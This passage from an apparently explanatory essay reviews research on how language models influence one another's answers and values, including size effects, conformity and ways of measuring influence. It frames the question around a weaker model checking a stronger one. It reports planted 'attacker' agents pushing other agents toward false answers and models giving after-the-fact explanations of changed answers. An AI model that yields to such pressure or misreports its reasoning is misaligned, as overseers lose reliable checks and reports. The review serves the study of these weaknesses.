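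The formulas work on any list of numbers, though. An experimenter could replace the embedding with a model's caution scores for patches, payments and contracts, and pull would then measure movement as a share of the distance between two value profiles. The self-play endpoints must be far apart, because if they nearly coincide, the formula divides by a number close to zero and a trivial change produces a huge score.

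### Splitting a table of pairs

Dominance describes one pair of models at a time, so it can't distinguish a persuasive speaker from an easily moved listener. That requires comparing several speakers and listeners, as in the invented table below. The speakers are fast versions of three sizes of model, and the listeners are cautious versions of the same three sizes. Each number is how many points the listener moved towards the speaker.

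| Speaker | Small listener | Medium listener | Large listener | Speaker's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 49 | 30 | 26 | 35 |
| Medium | 60 | 35 | 25 | 40 |
| Large | 71 | 40 | 24 | 45 |
| Listener's average | 60 | 35 | 25 | 40 |

Hoff (2018), in *Additive and multiplicative effects network models*, writes the social relations model's split of each entry as

$$y_{AB} = \mu + a_A + b_B + \varepsilon_{AB}$$

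Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_A$ is the speaker's effect, $b_B$ is the listener's effect and $\varepsilon_{AB}$ is the remainder for that pair. When the large model speaks to the small one, $\mu = 40$, $a_A = 5$, $b_B = 20$ and $\varepsilon_{AB} = 6$.

Summing the squared effects over the nine cells gives 150 for speakers, 1,950 for listeners and 144 for pairs. Listeners therefore account for 87% of the variation, speakers for 7% and pairs for 6%. An experiment with only the small and large models would show the large speaker moving the small listener by 71 points and the small speaker moving the large listener by 26. Only 10 points of that 45-point difference come from the difference between the speakers, and the other 35 come from the small model being easier to move. Without separating the two, a reader could mistake the whole difference for persuasive power. Laustsen and colleagues,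 who score influence as the shift in the probability of a listener's label, average over rows and columns in the same way.

When the same models serve as both speakers and listeners, Hoff's version of the social relations model estimates how far each model moves others, how far others move it, and how these two effects are related. In trade among 30 countries, those that export a lot also tend to import a lot. For language models, the relationship would show whether persuasive models are also hard to persuade. The prediction that stronger models pass on their values assumes that they are. Hoff's model also estimates whether A moves B further than these effects predict when B does the same to A.

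The pair's share can be much larger than in the invented table. In an example about who seeks advice from whom in an organization, *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (2019) attributes 23% of the variation to one party, 43% to the other and 34% to the pair. If AI models showed a similar split, tests of each model's general persuasiveness and susceptibility would leave much of the outcome unexplained.

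### Is it the gap, or two separate abilities?

Once the table is complete, ability can take the place of the separate speaker and listener effects. Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the two models' accuracy when each works alone. A simple equation for A's influence on B is

$$I_{A\to B} = m + s\,c_A - r\,c_B$$

The constant $m$ sets the general level. The coefficient $s$ is the extra influence a speaker gains from each point of ability, and $r$ is the extra resistance a listener gains. (This $s$ is not the one in the value-swap arithmetic, which stood for the whole effect of size on dominance.)

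People often speak of a capability gap as if only the difference between the models mattered. In the equation, this is the special case where $s = r$:

$$I_{A\to B} = m + s\,(c_A - c_B)$$

An experiment has to test whether this holds. Suppose the small, medium and large models in the invented table score 50%, 70% and 90%. The medium speaker is 20 points ahead of the small listener, and the large speaker is as far ahead of the medium listener. If only the gap mattered, both listeners would move equally far, but in the table the small listener moves 60 points and the medium listener moves 40. Fitting the full equation gives $s = 0.25$ and $r = 0.875$, so a point of ability adds 3.5 times as much to resistance as it does to persuasion.

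A convenient way to run the test is to rewrite the equation in terms of the gap and the total:

$$I_{A\to B} = m + \frac{s+r}{2}(c_A - c_B) + \frac{s-r}{2}(c_A + c_B)$$

If only the gap in ability matters, the last term is zero, and two weak models influence each other as much as two strong ones with the same gap. A nonzero term means the general level of ability matters too.

Dominance scores can't settle this. If dominance is the difference between the influence in each direction, then

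$$I_{A\to B} - I_{B\to A} = (s + r)(c_A - c_B)$$

The constant drops out, and $s$ and $r$ appear only as a sum. A study that reports only dominance, or only who won, will therefore seem to find a pure gap effect even if ability does nothing for speakers. The distinction between $s$ and $r$ matters to the hospital because if $r$ is large and $s$ is close to zero, a more capable checker would help, but replacing the model that writes the plans with a weaker one would not. If $s$ is large and $r$ is close to zero, only the replacement would help.

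The number of models limits this test more than the number of conversations does. Seven models make 42 ordered pairs but give only seven values of ability. In Hoff's trade data, a simple regression that treated every pair of countries as independent found that countries whose citizens had more access to government exported more, with an estimate about four times its standard error. Once the model allowed for each country appearing in many pairs, the estimate was the same, but its standard error was now larger than the estimate. With only a few models, failing to find a difference between $s$ and $r$ is weak evidence that they are equal, so an interval for $s - r$ is more informative than a report of "no significant difference".

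### Is the change real?

A model may change its answer when it reconsiders, even without a partner. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions, and the study followed up 1,040 on which they disagreed. Each copy answered these again under three separate conditions, starting from the same point each time. The copies changed 37.0% of answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw the other copies' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the others' reasoning.

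This instability varies widely between models. On the same test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. If these two debated, Qwen would look easy to persuade even if it ignored everything DeepSeek wrote. An experiment on unequal models therefore needs to run this control on each model separately.

Hao and colleagues also tried to separate conformity from persuasion. Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same when reconsidered, 29.3% (95% interval 27.5 to 31.2) switched to a peer's answer when the copy saw only what the others had chosen. The researchers call this strict conformity. Another 487 answers changed to a peer's only when the copy could read the reasoning, which is closer to persuasion. Of these, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. These questions have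 right answers, so switching to a peer's answer can be sensible even without seeing the reasoning.

Even when a model changes its answer after reading a peer's reasoning, it may not be responding to the argument. In a further test, Hao and colleagues picked cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and had one peer give a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted that answer 64.8% of the time when the peer only asserted that it was correct, 78.2% when the peer added generic text that didn't address the question, and 87.0% when the peer argued for it. For DeepSeek, however, adding the generic text cut adoption from 23.8% to 11.8%.

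A model's own explanation of why it changed its answer is poor evidence too. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate multiple-choice questions, some of them about moral judgment and safety. In a control, the copies reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. The researchers made each model answer right after it read its peers' messages, before it wrote any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the answers that changed in debate had already changed by then, against 22.3% in the control. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. So in many cases, the model wrote its reasons after its answer had already changed.

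A model can also say one thing in front of its partner and another in private, as Kelman's category of compliance suggests. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a model discuss a factual question for 16 rounds while one or three of them, the attackers, kept asserting a false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each of the other agents for its answer in a separate call that the group couldn't see. Across six models, 44.8% of these agents ended with the false answer in private when there was one attacker and 60.5% when there were three, compared with 0.6% when there were none.

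The private answers changed much more than the public ones. With three attackers, the agents held the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it in the discussion in only 19.7%. Most earlier studies that compared the two found the reverse, with models agreeing in public and keeping their own view in private. An experimenter therefore can't correct a transcript by assuming it always overstates or always understates the change. Opinions show a similar mismatch. In *To Manipulate or Not*, the stance implied by a model's replies matched its separate rating in only about a third of turns.

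Huang and colleagues tested whether the agents in their study were just reporting what the group had said by putting new questions to the same agents at the same point in the discussion. When the researchers asked for the agent's own view, 86.4% of the false answers remained. The figure was the same when they hid which earlier messages the agent had written, so the agents weren't simply staying consistent with themselves. This is good evidence that the agents weren't merely complying, but the recent discussion was still in their context, so it doesn't show that the false answers would remain without it.

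The same study gives a reason not to choose a checker by its test scores alone. HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B were both correct on 85% of the facts in one dataset before the discussion. Under pressure from three attackers, HY3 abandoned its correct answers on 25% of those facts, and GPT-OSS-120B did so on 80%. The study covered only six models, so it shows that equally accurate models can differ in how well they resist pressure, but not how often they do.

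A change may also fade when the conversation turns to something else. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked three models for their stance on contested claims before a persuasive message, just after it, and again after eight unrelated questions and answers. When the message appealed to authority, 90.3% of GPT-4.1 nano's stances changed at first and 69.4% were still changed at the end. But persistence alone doesn't show that persuasion caused the change, because 51.5% of stances also changed and stayed changed when the researchers used no persuasive tactic. The appeal to authority therefore added about 18 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, 86.7% of stances changed and stayed changed without a tactic, and every tactic lowered that figure.

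Jeong and colleagues then looked for effects on later work, which they call persuasion propagation. Agents that had read a persuasive message on an unrelated subject spent 95.9 seconds on a web research task, compared with 61.5 seconds for agents that had read a neutral message and 83.1 seconds for agents that had read neither. Much of the difference between the first two groups may therefore come from the neutral message. The results were also broadly similar whether or not the persuasive message had changed the agent's stance, and greater susceptibility didn't reliably predict larger changes in behaviour. Time spent searching is also weak evidence about an agent's values.

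The hospital would need a later task in which caution and speed lead to different choices. It could have the small model discuss the patch with the large one, give it eight unrelated jobs, and then ask it about the suspicious payment in a separate call. A second copy of the small model would discuss the patch with another copy of itself, then get the same jobs and the same question. If only the first copy released the payment, and did so repeatedly, the large model's influence would be the likely cause.

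## Varying model size

In October 2026, Laustsen and colleagues tested whether the larger of two models has more influence, using answers rather than values. They paired large and small models from the same maker and found no consistent advantage for the larger one. In two of the three families, the two models shifted each other's answers by about the same amount. If the same is true of values, the hospital can't rely on a bigger model to protect its cautious plans.

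### One exchange between two models

The study used seven models that anyone can download: Gemma 3 with 4 and 27 billion parameters, Llama with 8 and 70 billion, Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion. The models judged whether comments were sarcastic or literal and whether statements were positive or negative in tone, and answered yes-or-no commonsense questions. These tasks had 238,682 items in all.

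Each model first answered every item ten times on its own, with a short explanation. When two models disagreed, the listener received its own earlier answer and explanation alongside the speaker's, then answered again. The two models then swapped roles on the same items. The four largest models all interacted with one another, while each small model interacted only with the larger model in its family and a copy of itself.

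For item $i$, let $p_B^y(i)$ be the share of runs in which listener B chose answer $y$ alone, and $p_{B|A}^y(i)$ the share in which it chose $y$ after speaker A argued for it. The shift is

$$\Delta^{y}_{B|A}(i) = p^{y}_{B|A}(i) - p^{y}_{B}(i)$$

Suppose a listener working alone calls a comment sarcastic in seven runs out of ten. After reading arguments that the comment is literal, it answers "literal" in eight runs instead of three, a shift of 0.5. After reading arguments for "sarcastic", it gives that answer in nine runs instead of seven, a shift of 0.2. The influence score for this comment is the sum, 0.7. Averaging over all $N$ items, and writing $\neg y$ for the other answer, gives the pair's score:

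$$\Delta_{B|A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\Delta^{y}_{B|A}(i) + \Delta^{\neg y}_{B|A}(i)\right)$$

A score of 0 means that the speaker had no effect, and 1 means that the listener always changed its answer. A separate backfire score, from 0 to −1, measures shifts away from the speaker. If the listener in the example had answered "literal" in only one run, the shift would have been −0.2. The researchers calculated both scores separately for each kind of disagreement (such as two firm models, or a firm one and a wavering one) and gave each kind equal weight.

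Most influence scores were above 0.5, so a single short message was often enough to change an answer. Backfire occurred in about 15% of exchanges on sarcasm, 12% on commonsense and 7% on sentiment.

### Large against small

Laustsen and colleagues averaged each model's influence over both listeners in its family, and the larger model was always the more persuasive speaker. But one of those listeners was a copy of the speaker, and the copies account for most of the advantage. On sentiment, the large Gemma moved its copy by 0.96 and the small Gemma moved its copy by 0.63. The large Gemma may argue better, or it may be easier to persuade. Copies can disagree only on items that the model answers inconsistently, so these scores come from an unusual set of items.

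Without the self-pairs, the size advantage disappeared. Averaging the scores that the paper lists for each kind of disagreement gives these figures for Gemma and Qwen:

| Family | Task | Large moves small | Small moves large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (4B and 27B) | Sarcasm | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| | Commonsense | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| | Sentiment | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Qwen (7B and 72B) | Sarcasm | 0.49 | 0.16 |
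| | Commonsense | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| | Sentiment | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The two Gemma models influenced each other about equally, while the large Qwen model clearly dominated the small one. The Llama pair looked more like the Gemma pair. On sarcasm, the small Llama model moved the large one by 0.47, and the large one moved the small one by 0.41.

The second of those Llama figures is hard to interpret. The small Llama adopted one of the two labels nearly every time the large Llama argued for it, but never adopted the other. Even when both models had agreed on the other label, the small Llama usually abandoned it when asked again. It seems to have been drifting towards the first label regardless of what the large Llama said. A control in which the small Llama reconsidered its answer alone would have revealed this.

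Mixed pairs also can't show whether larger models argue better, because the larger speaker always faces the smaller listener. The paper's detailed results allow a comparison that keeps the listener the same and changes the speaker:

| Listener | Speaker | Sarcasm | Commonsense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | Gemma 4B | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| | Llama 70B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
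| | Qwen 72B | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 72B | Qwen 7B | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| | Gemma 27B | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| | Llama 70B | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

When Gemma 27B was the listener, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma did about as well as Llama 70B on sarcasm and sentiment. It did clearly worse than all three bigger speakers on commonsense, perhaps because knowledge matters more there. When Qwen 72B was the listener, the small Qwen did badly, but so did Llama 70B, which has ten times as many parameters. The Qwen exception may therefore have more to do with a listener that is hard to sway than with a weak speaker. These comparisons are rough because each pair was tested on the items its two models disagreed about, which differ from pair to pair.

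Laustsen and colleagues also report that smaller speakers cause more backfire overall. They suggest that a listener treats a poor explanation as support for its own view. In Gemma, however, this result also comes from the self-pairs. On commonsense, the small Gemma's backfire score with its own copy was −0.48, against −0.13 for the large one. When the two sizes met, the large speaker caused slightly more backfire (−0.35) than the small one (−0.25). The pattern holds in the mixed Qwen pairs. On sarcasm, the small Qwen caused backfire of −0.47 in the large one, which caused only −0.27 in the small one. But a speaker doesn't have to be small to cause strong backfire, since Llama 70B caused even more in the large Qwen (−0.58).

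The outcome depended more on which model was listening than on which was speaking. Across the four largest models and three tasks, the standard deviation was 0.19 for susceptibility and 0.10 for persuasiveness. Size doesn't explain the differences in susceptibility. Gemma 27B was the most susceptible on every task, with average scores between 0.78 and 0.89. GPT-OSS, the smallest of the four, had the lowest susceptibility of any model on sarcasm, at 0.28. Models that answered more consistently when alone also tended to be more susceptible (a rank correlation of 0.61), the opposite of what one might expect.

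### The speaker's argument or the listener's own answer?

Laustsen and colleagues ran further tests on the sarcasm task to find out what the listeners were responding to. In one, they removed the listener's own earlier answer from the prompt. Qwen 72B's influence score with Llama 70B as the speaker rose from 0.13 to 0.76, and its backfire score shrank from −0.58 to −0.03. Llama's influence score with Qwen as the speaker stayed at 0.53. So Qwen had been resisting because its earlier answer was in the prompt. Most of its backfire probably had the same cause, since an uncertain model may return to its earlier answer if the prompt includes it.

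They then restored the earlier answers but removed the explanations, leaving only the two labels. Llama's score fell from 0.53 to 0.45, so most of its movement didn't depend on any argument from Qwen. Qwen's score rose from 0.13 to 0.53, so its earlier label protected it much less when it couldn't see its own reasons. The hospital might therefore make the small model a firmer checker by having it write down its verdict and reasons before it reads the large model's plan. The Llama results suggest that this may do nothing for some models.

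The explanation swap tested whether a listener is influenced more by what an answer says or by whose answer it is. Using Llama 70B and GPT-OSS 20B, the researchers presented the speaker's answer and explanation as the listener's own, and the listener's as the speaker's. With GPT-OSS as the listener, the swap raised the influence score from 0.11 to 0.39. With Llama as the listener, it lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.43. If only ownership mattered, neither score should have changed. Both changes favour the explanations that GPT-OSS wrote, so content clearly mattered.

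The score of only 0.39 suggests that GPT-OSS also often kept whichever answer the prompt presented as its own. If it had judged by content alone, it should have chosen the explanation it actually wrote nearly every time, regardless of how the prompt labeled it.

The swap is also a clear case of a smaller model writing the more persuasive explanations. GPT-OSS's explanations averaged 23 words, against 7 for Llama's, which were often bare remarks such as "Tone implies annoyance or frustration." It isn't clear whether GPT-OSS's were more persuasive because the reasoning was better or because there was more of it. GPT-OSS is a newer model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering, so this pair differs in much more than size.

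### Four sizes of an older Qwen model

Testing only two sizes per model family can show a difference between them but not the shape of the trend. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025) tested Qwen 1.5 at 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found that susceptibility peaked at 7 billion. Alibaba released these models in February 2024, and they are weak by current standards.

This study measured opinions. Each speaker played a persona, such as a Ghanaian fisherman or a Russian AI researcher, and wrote an argument about a statement from a collection of propaganda. Each listener, also playing a persona, rated the statement in five ways before and after reading the argument. Some questions asked whether it was true and others whether it was false, so that a habit of agreeing wouldn't look like a belief. Roy turned the ratings before and after into two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, and measured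 the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. A JSD of 0 means that the ratings kept the same pattern.

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.14 when it listened to a copy of itself. The 14-billion model scored 0.01 with its own copy, and no higher when it listened to the 1.8- or 4-billion model. The 1.8-billion model was also hard to move, typically scoring 0.03 to 0.05 whichever model was speaking. Comparing only the 1.8- and 7-billion models would therefore suggest that larger models are easier to move, while comparing only the 7- and 14-billion models would suggest the opposite. The results of Laustsen and colleagues could likewise depend on which pairs they chose.

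The smallest and largest models may have had low scores for different reasons that the measure can't separate. The 14-billion-parameter model may have kept its view after processing the argument, while the 1.8-billion-parameter model may have barely processed it. The measure also omits the direction of change, so a listener that moved away from the speaker's view (backfire) would score the same as one that moved toward it (persuasion). The peak at 7 billion parameters could therefore be partly due to backfire.

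Roy's comparison across model families also gives little evidence that larger models are more persuasive. Phi-3-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, was among the three most persuasive of the nine models, ahead of every Qwen model, including the one with 14 billion parameters. It was also the easiest to persuade. Mistral-Nemo, the most persuasive model, was nearly as easy to persuade.

### Larger models facing a group

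Size seems to help more when a model has to keep a correct answer while several others disagree. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested twelve Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered questions alone. The researchers then repeated the questions it had got right, after showing it answers from seven scripted participants who all gave the same wrong answer without explanation. The models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time.

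Larger models switched somewhat less, but the link wasn't statistically significant (rank correlation −0.47, p = 0.13). When one of the seven gave the right answer, the correlation strengthened to −0.68 (p = 0.015). With twelve models, these two correlations are too close to tell apart (their 95% intervals run from roughly −0.82 to 0.15 and from −0.90 to −0.17), so they don't show that size protects a model only when it has an ally. When the models reasoned before answering, size predicted resistance even without an ally (−0.78, p = 0.003).

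Adding more allies shows the difference between sizes better. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched to the wrong one:

| Model size | No ally | 1 ally | 2 allies | 3 allies | 4 allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4B (2 models) | 27.8 | 29.2 | 25.2 | 15.2 | 3.5 |
| 7B to 14B (6 models) | 10.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| 27B and above (4 models) | 7.1 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

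The large models improved with every added ally. For the smaller models, one or two allies made little difference or made results slightly worse, and the wrong answer lost most of its influence only as the allies approached a majority of the seven. The smaller models seem to have responded to how many others gave each answer, while the large ones could benefit from a single ally confirming information they already had.

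That knowledge may explain much of the size effect. Models conformed most on the tasks they found hardest, and larger models solved far more of the questions alone (a rank correlation of 0.95 between size and accuracy). A small model that barely got a question right has less reason to stick to its answer. This kind of resistance might not help the hospital when its models disagree about how much to value caution, because a bigger model has no correct answer to fall back on.

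The study mainly examined group identity. When the prompt described the seven participants as members of the model's own family, the model switched 16.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% when it described them as GPT models. Even when the groups were meaningless, labelled only blue and green, the model switched 16.4% of the time for its own group and 4.2% for the other. These gaps are larger than the one between medium and large models in the table. Researchers who tell a small Gemma that it is talking to a large Llama could therefore mistake an effect of the name for an effect of size. Most of these identity effects faded when the models reasoned first.

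Studies of capability, as opposed to size, have conflicting results. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, August 2026) found no correlation between capability and conformity across eight models (0.07, p = 0.87). In each group, 20 copies of one model discussed a policy, such as a return to the office. The prompt told 16 of them that they privately opposed the policy and wanted to fit in. Between 64% and 94% of these opponents went along with the policy in public. GPT-4o-mini, which YS calls the least capable of the eight, conformed least.

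This is weak evidence that capability doesn't matter. With eight models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.67 to 0.74, which is consistent with a strong correlation in either direction. The study also counted neutral statements as conforming, and it measured whether models voiced an opinion that the prompt had assigned to them. A capable model might conform more only because it is better at playing someone who wants to fit in. When YS removed the instruction to fit in and the description of what others seemed to think, Llama 3.3 70B's conformity fell from 92% to 52%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 79% to 89%, so those parts of the prompt can't fully explain the conformity.

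Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found that more capable models were less influenced by the choices of other copies. They had thousands of copies of a model, one after another, read lyrics and recommend the songs they liked from a list of 48 new ones. Some copies could see how often earlier copies had recommended each song. The researchers measured how far these copies' recommendations differed from those of copies that couldn't see the counts. Across 13 models, the rank correlation between this difference and scores on a general intelligence index was −0.85 when the list put popular songs first and −0.55 when the order was random. Because the task was a matter of taste, the result can't be due to more capable models knowing the right answer.

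However, reasoning might explain it. The five models that reason before answering had most of the higher scores, and when popular songs came first, the other eight strayed 3.2 times as far on average. Even here, size alone is a poor guide to how far a model strays. Of all 13 models, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma strayed furthest when popular songs came first, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma strayed furthest when the order was random.

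### Why would size matter?

Larger models might argue better. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger speakers persuaded more both in a single message and over three rounds. Every speaker faced the same listener, Llama 3.1 8B, so differences between listeners can't explain the result. But the study's examples of large models include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, whose makers haven't disclosed their sizes and whose training also differs from that of the small models. The result also may not hold for a larger listener. In the study by Laustsen and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma's weaker showing on commonsense fits the idea that larger models argue better, but GPT-OSS's persuasive explanations and Llama's readiness to change its answer without reading any argument don't.

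Another possibility is that larger models hold their views better. The large Qwen's resistance to the small one fits this explanation, as do the results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 and the large models that Soffer and colleagues tested. Gemma 27B is a clear counterexample, since it gave way to nearly every other model, including one about a seventh of its size. Qwen 72B, the only listener whose resistance Laustsen and colleagues examined closely, resisted far less once it could no longer see its earlier answer. Some of larger models' apparent firmness may therefore depend on how the experimenter writes the prompt.

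A larger model might also yield more often because it is better at recognising good arguments. If so, it should be selective, moving a long way for strong arguments and very little for weak ones. Gemma 27B was selective on commonsense, where the 4-billion-parameter Gemma moved it by 0.51 and the bigger speakers moved it by 0.72 to 0.87. On sentiment, every speaker moved it by 0.81 to 0.90, which looks more like general agreeableness. Laustsen and colleagues also found that small listeners gained more accuracy from large speakers than large listeners gained from small ones. That may be because large speakers were right more often, but large listeners that moved as far as Gemma 27B did should have gained more if they had yielded only to good arguments.

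A better test would give listeners of at least three sizes the same strong and weak arguments, all by one author. If larger models hold their views more firmly, both kinds of argument should move them less. If they are better judges of arguments, the difference between their responses to strong and weak ones should grow with size. The sizes should extend beyond 72 billion parameters, the largest in these within-family comparisons. The models should also come from the same release, unlike the two Llamas that Laustsen and colleagues paired, which were versions 3.1 and 3.3. They should run at full precision, too. Laustsen and colleagues used versions compressed to 4 bits per weight, and nobody knows whether that makes a small model easier to sway than a large one.

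Values have no answer key, so the experimenter would also have to decide what counts as a strong argument. One way is to use arguments that depend on a checkable fact. For example, the claim that forty hospitals installed the fix safely is a good reason to install it tonight only if it is true. The experimenter would still need choices about payments to show whether a value had changed.

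## Moral judgments and values in unequal pairs

A model can't become more accurate by deferring to an abler partner on a moral question with no agreed answer, so influence might work quite differently there than on factual questions. Still, as with factual answers, models seem to differ more in how easily they are persuaded to change a moral verdict than in how well they persuade, and size seems to poorly predict which one gives way. There is much less evidence about values.

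### Ambiguous and clear cases

*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, November 2024) reports an early pairwise experiment on moral persuasion. The researchers used eight models and 100 scenarios in which a reasonable person could defend either of two actions. One model, the listener, first chose an action in each scenario. Another, the speaker, then tried to persuade it to choose the other action over four turns. The researchers then asked the listener to choose again, with the conversation still in its context.

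They measured the change in action likelihood. Let $p_i$ be the share of runs in which the listener chose a given action in scenario $i$ before the conversation, and $p_i'$ the share afterwards. Over $N$ comparisons,

$$\mathrm{CAL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|p_i' - p_i\right|$$

A listener that chose the action in nine of ten runs before the conversation and four of ten afterwards adds 0.5 to the score. Like Roy's measure, the formula ignores the direction of the change. Random variation also raises the score instead of cancelling out. The study had no control in which the listener reconsidered alone.

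Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their choice in almost half of the scenarios, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed theirs much less often. Models of different sizes from the same company behaved very differently, but the researchers found no clear predictor of susceptibility. The largest models were the least susceptible, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of Claude 3 Haiku, which was by far the most susceptible.

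When Llama 3.1 70B tried to persuade Claude 3 Haiku, the change in action likelihood was 0.49 on ambiguous scenarios and 0.06 on clear ones. The speaker and listener were the same both times, so the difference came from the scenarios. A listener that always gave way would have shifted substantially on both. The hospital's small model might therefore refuse a plan that plainly endangers patients but still give way on whether to wait a day before installing a fix.

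A model whose verdicts are easy to change may still have a stable moral outlook. In a separate test, Huang, Pi and Mougan told models to reason as utilitarians, as deontologists (who put duties first) or as virtue ethicists, and then gave them a questionnaire about broad moral concerns. Claude 3 Haiku's scores stayed fairly stable, while GPT-4o's changed considerably, even though GPT-4o was hard to persuade in the scenarios. This comparison is only suggestive, because an instruction to adopt a philosophy differs from a partner's argument.

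### Three models judge everyday dilemmas

Models of similar ability can differ widely in how often they revise a moral verdict. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used the 1,000 posts on which human commenters disagreed most. In the parallel version, two models gave verdicts at the same time, read each other's verdict and explanation, and judged again. The debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

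GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1% of dilemmas when it debated Claude and in 0.6% when it debated Gemini. Claude changed 28.2% of its verdicts against GPT-4.1, and Gemini changed 41.2%. These percentages include the many dilemmas on which the models agreed at once and had nothing to debate. Counting only the dilemmas on which they disagreed makes the contrast even larger:

| Pair | Initial disagreements | Verdicts changed by the first model | Verdicts changed by the second model |
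|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 339 | 31 (9%) | 282 (83%) |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 464 | 6 (1%) | 412 (89%) |
| Claude and Gemini | 470 | 341 (73%) | 333 (71%) |

One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 gave more consistent verdicts. When the researchers asked each model alone, GPT-4.1 repeated its opening verdict from the debates on about 86% of dilemmas, Claude on about 75% and Gemini on about 54%. Gemini's figure is low partly because it judged differently when the prompt described a debate. The models rank in the same order by how firmly they held their verdicts against one another, but three models are too few to establish that consistency was the reason. By contrast, Laustsen and colleagues found that more consistent models tended to be more easily swayed on factual labels.

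Another possible reason is that GPT-4.1 leaned heavily towards one verdict. It cleared the person who wrote the post in 79% to 85% of its opening verdicts, compared with 51% to 56% for Claude and Gemini. DeepSeek-V3.2, which the researchers tested separately, did so in 91% and was as firm as GPT-4.1. If most models lean towards clearing the writer, a model that starts with that verdict will have an advantage in debate, as the favoured values did in the conversations that Liscio and colleagues studied.

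Firmness can also be a habit that has little to do with ability. All three models changed their verdicts more often when the prompt gave consensus the same weight as correctness. GPT-4.1 had the largest increase but remained the firmest. It also lost most of its firmness when the models spoke in turn. Developers train models in how to handle disagreement, and tests of knowledge or reasoning don't measure the results of that training.

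Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tracked which values the models cited. Another model labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or family bonds. They measured the overlap between two explanations as the number of values they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. In debates that began with disagreement, this overlap rose by 30% to 60% if the models reached a consensus and by 6% to 17% if they didn't. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal boundaries and autonomy, while GPT-4.1 most often adopted empathy from Claude.

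This is weak evidence that values spread. A model that switches to its partner's verdict has to justify it, and has just read a justification. It may repeat those reasons without giving them any more weight in the next dilemma. The study didn't test this. When the researchers told the models to emphasize empathy in a further experiment, GPT-4.1 cited it in 49% of its messages to Claude, up from 26%, but the course of the debates hardly changed. So a model can cite a value much more often without becoming much easier or harder to persuade.

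The study also paired two sizes of Llama 3.1 with the same three partners. The 8-billion-parameter model changed its verdict in up to 45% of dilemmas, the highest rate of any model, yet it failed to reach agreement in 28% to 31% of them. The 70-billion-parameter model failed to reach agreement in only 8% to 15%. The smaller model often changed its verdict without agreeing with its partner in the end, so its high rate of change partly reflects instability.

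### Values expressed after reading other agents

In *ValueFlow*, Liu and colleagues measured expressed values with questions such as whether to value originality over following the crowd. A listener read responses to the question from five other agents and then wrote its own. Prompts pushed some of the five to endorse or reject the value as strongly as possible. The researchers scored every response from 0 to 10 and fitted a line relating the listener's score $y$ to the average score $\bar{x}$ of the responses it had read:

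$$y = \beta\bar{x} + c$$

The slope $\beta$ is their measure of susceptibility. If it is 0.6, a rise of 5 points in the other agents' average goes with a rise of 3 points in the listener's score. The averages over all 56 values were:

| Listener | Average susceptibility |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.32 |

Gemma 3 27B was the most susceptible model here, as it was in Laustsen and colleagues' experiments on factual labels. The table doesn't show the effect of size, because no two of these open models come from the same family.

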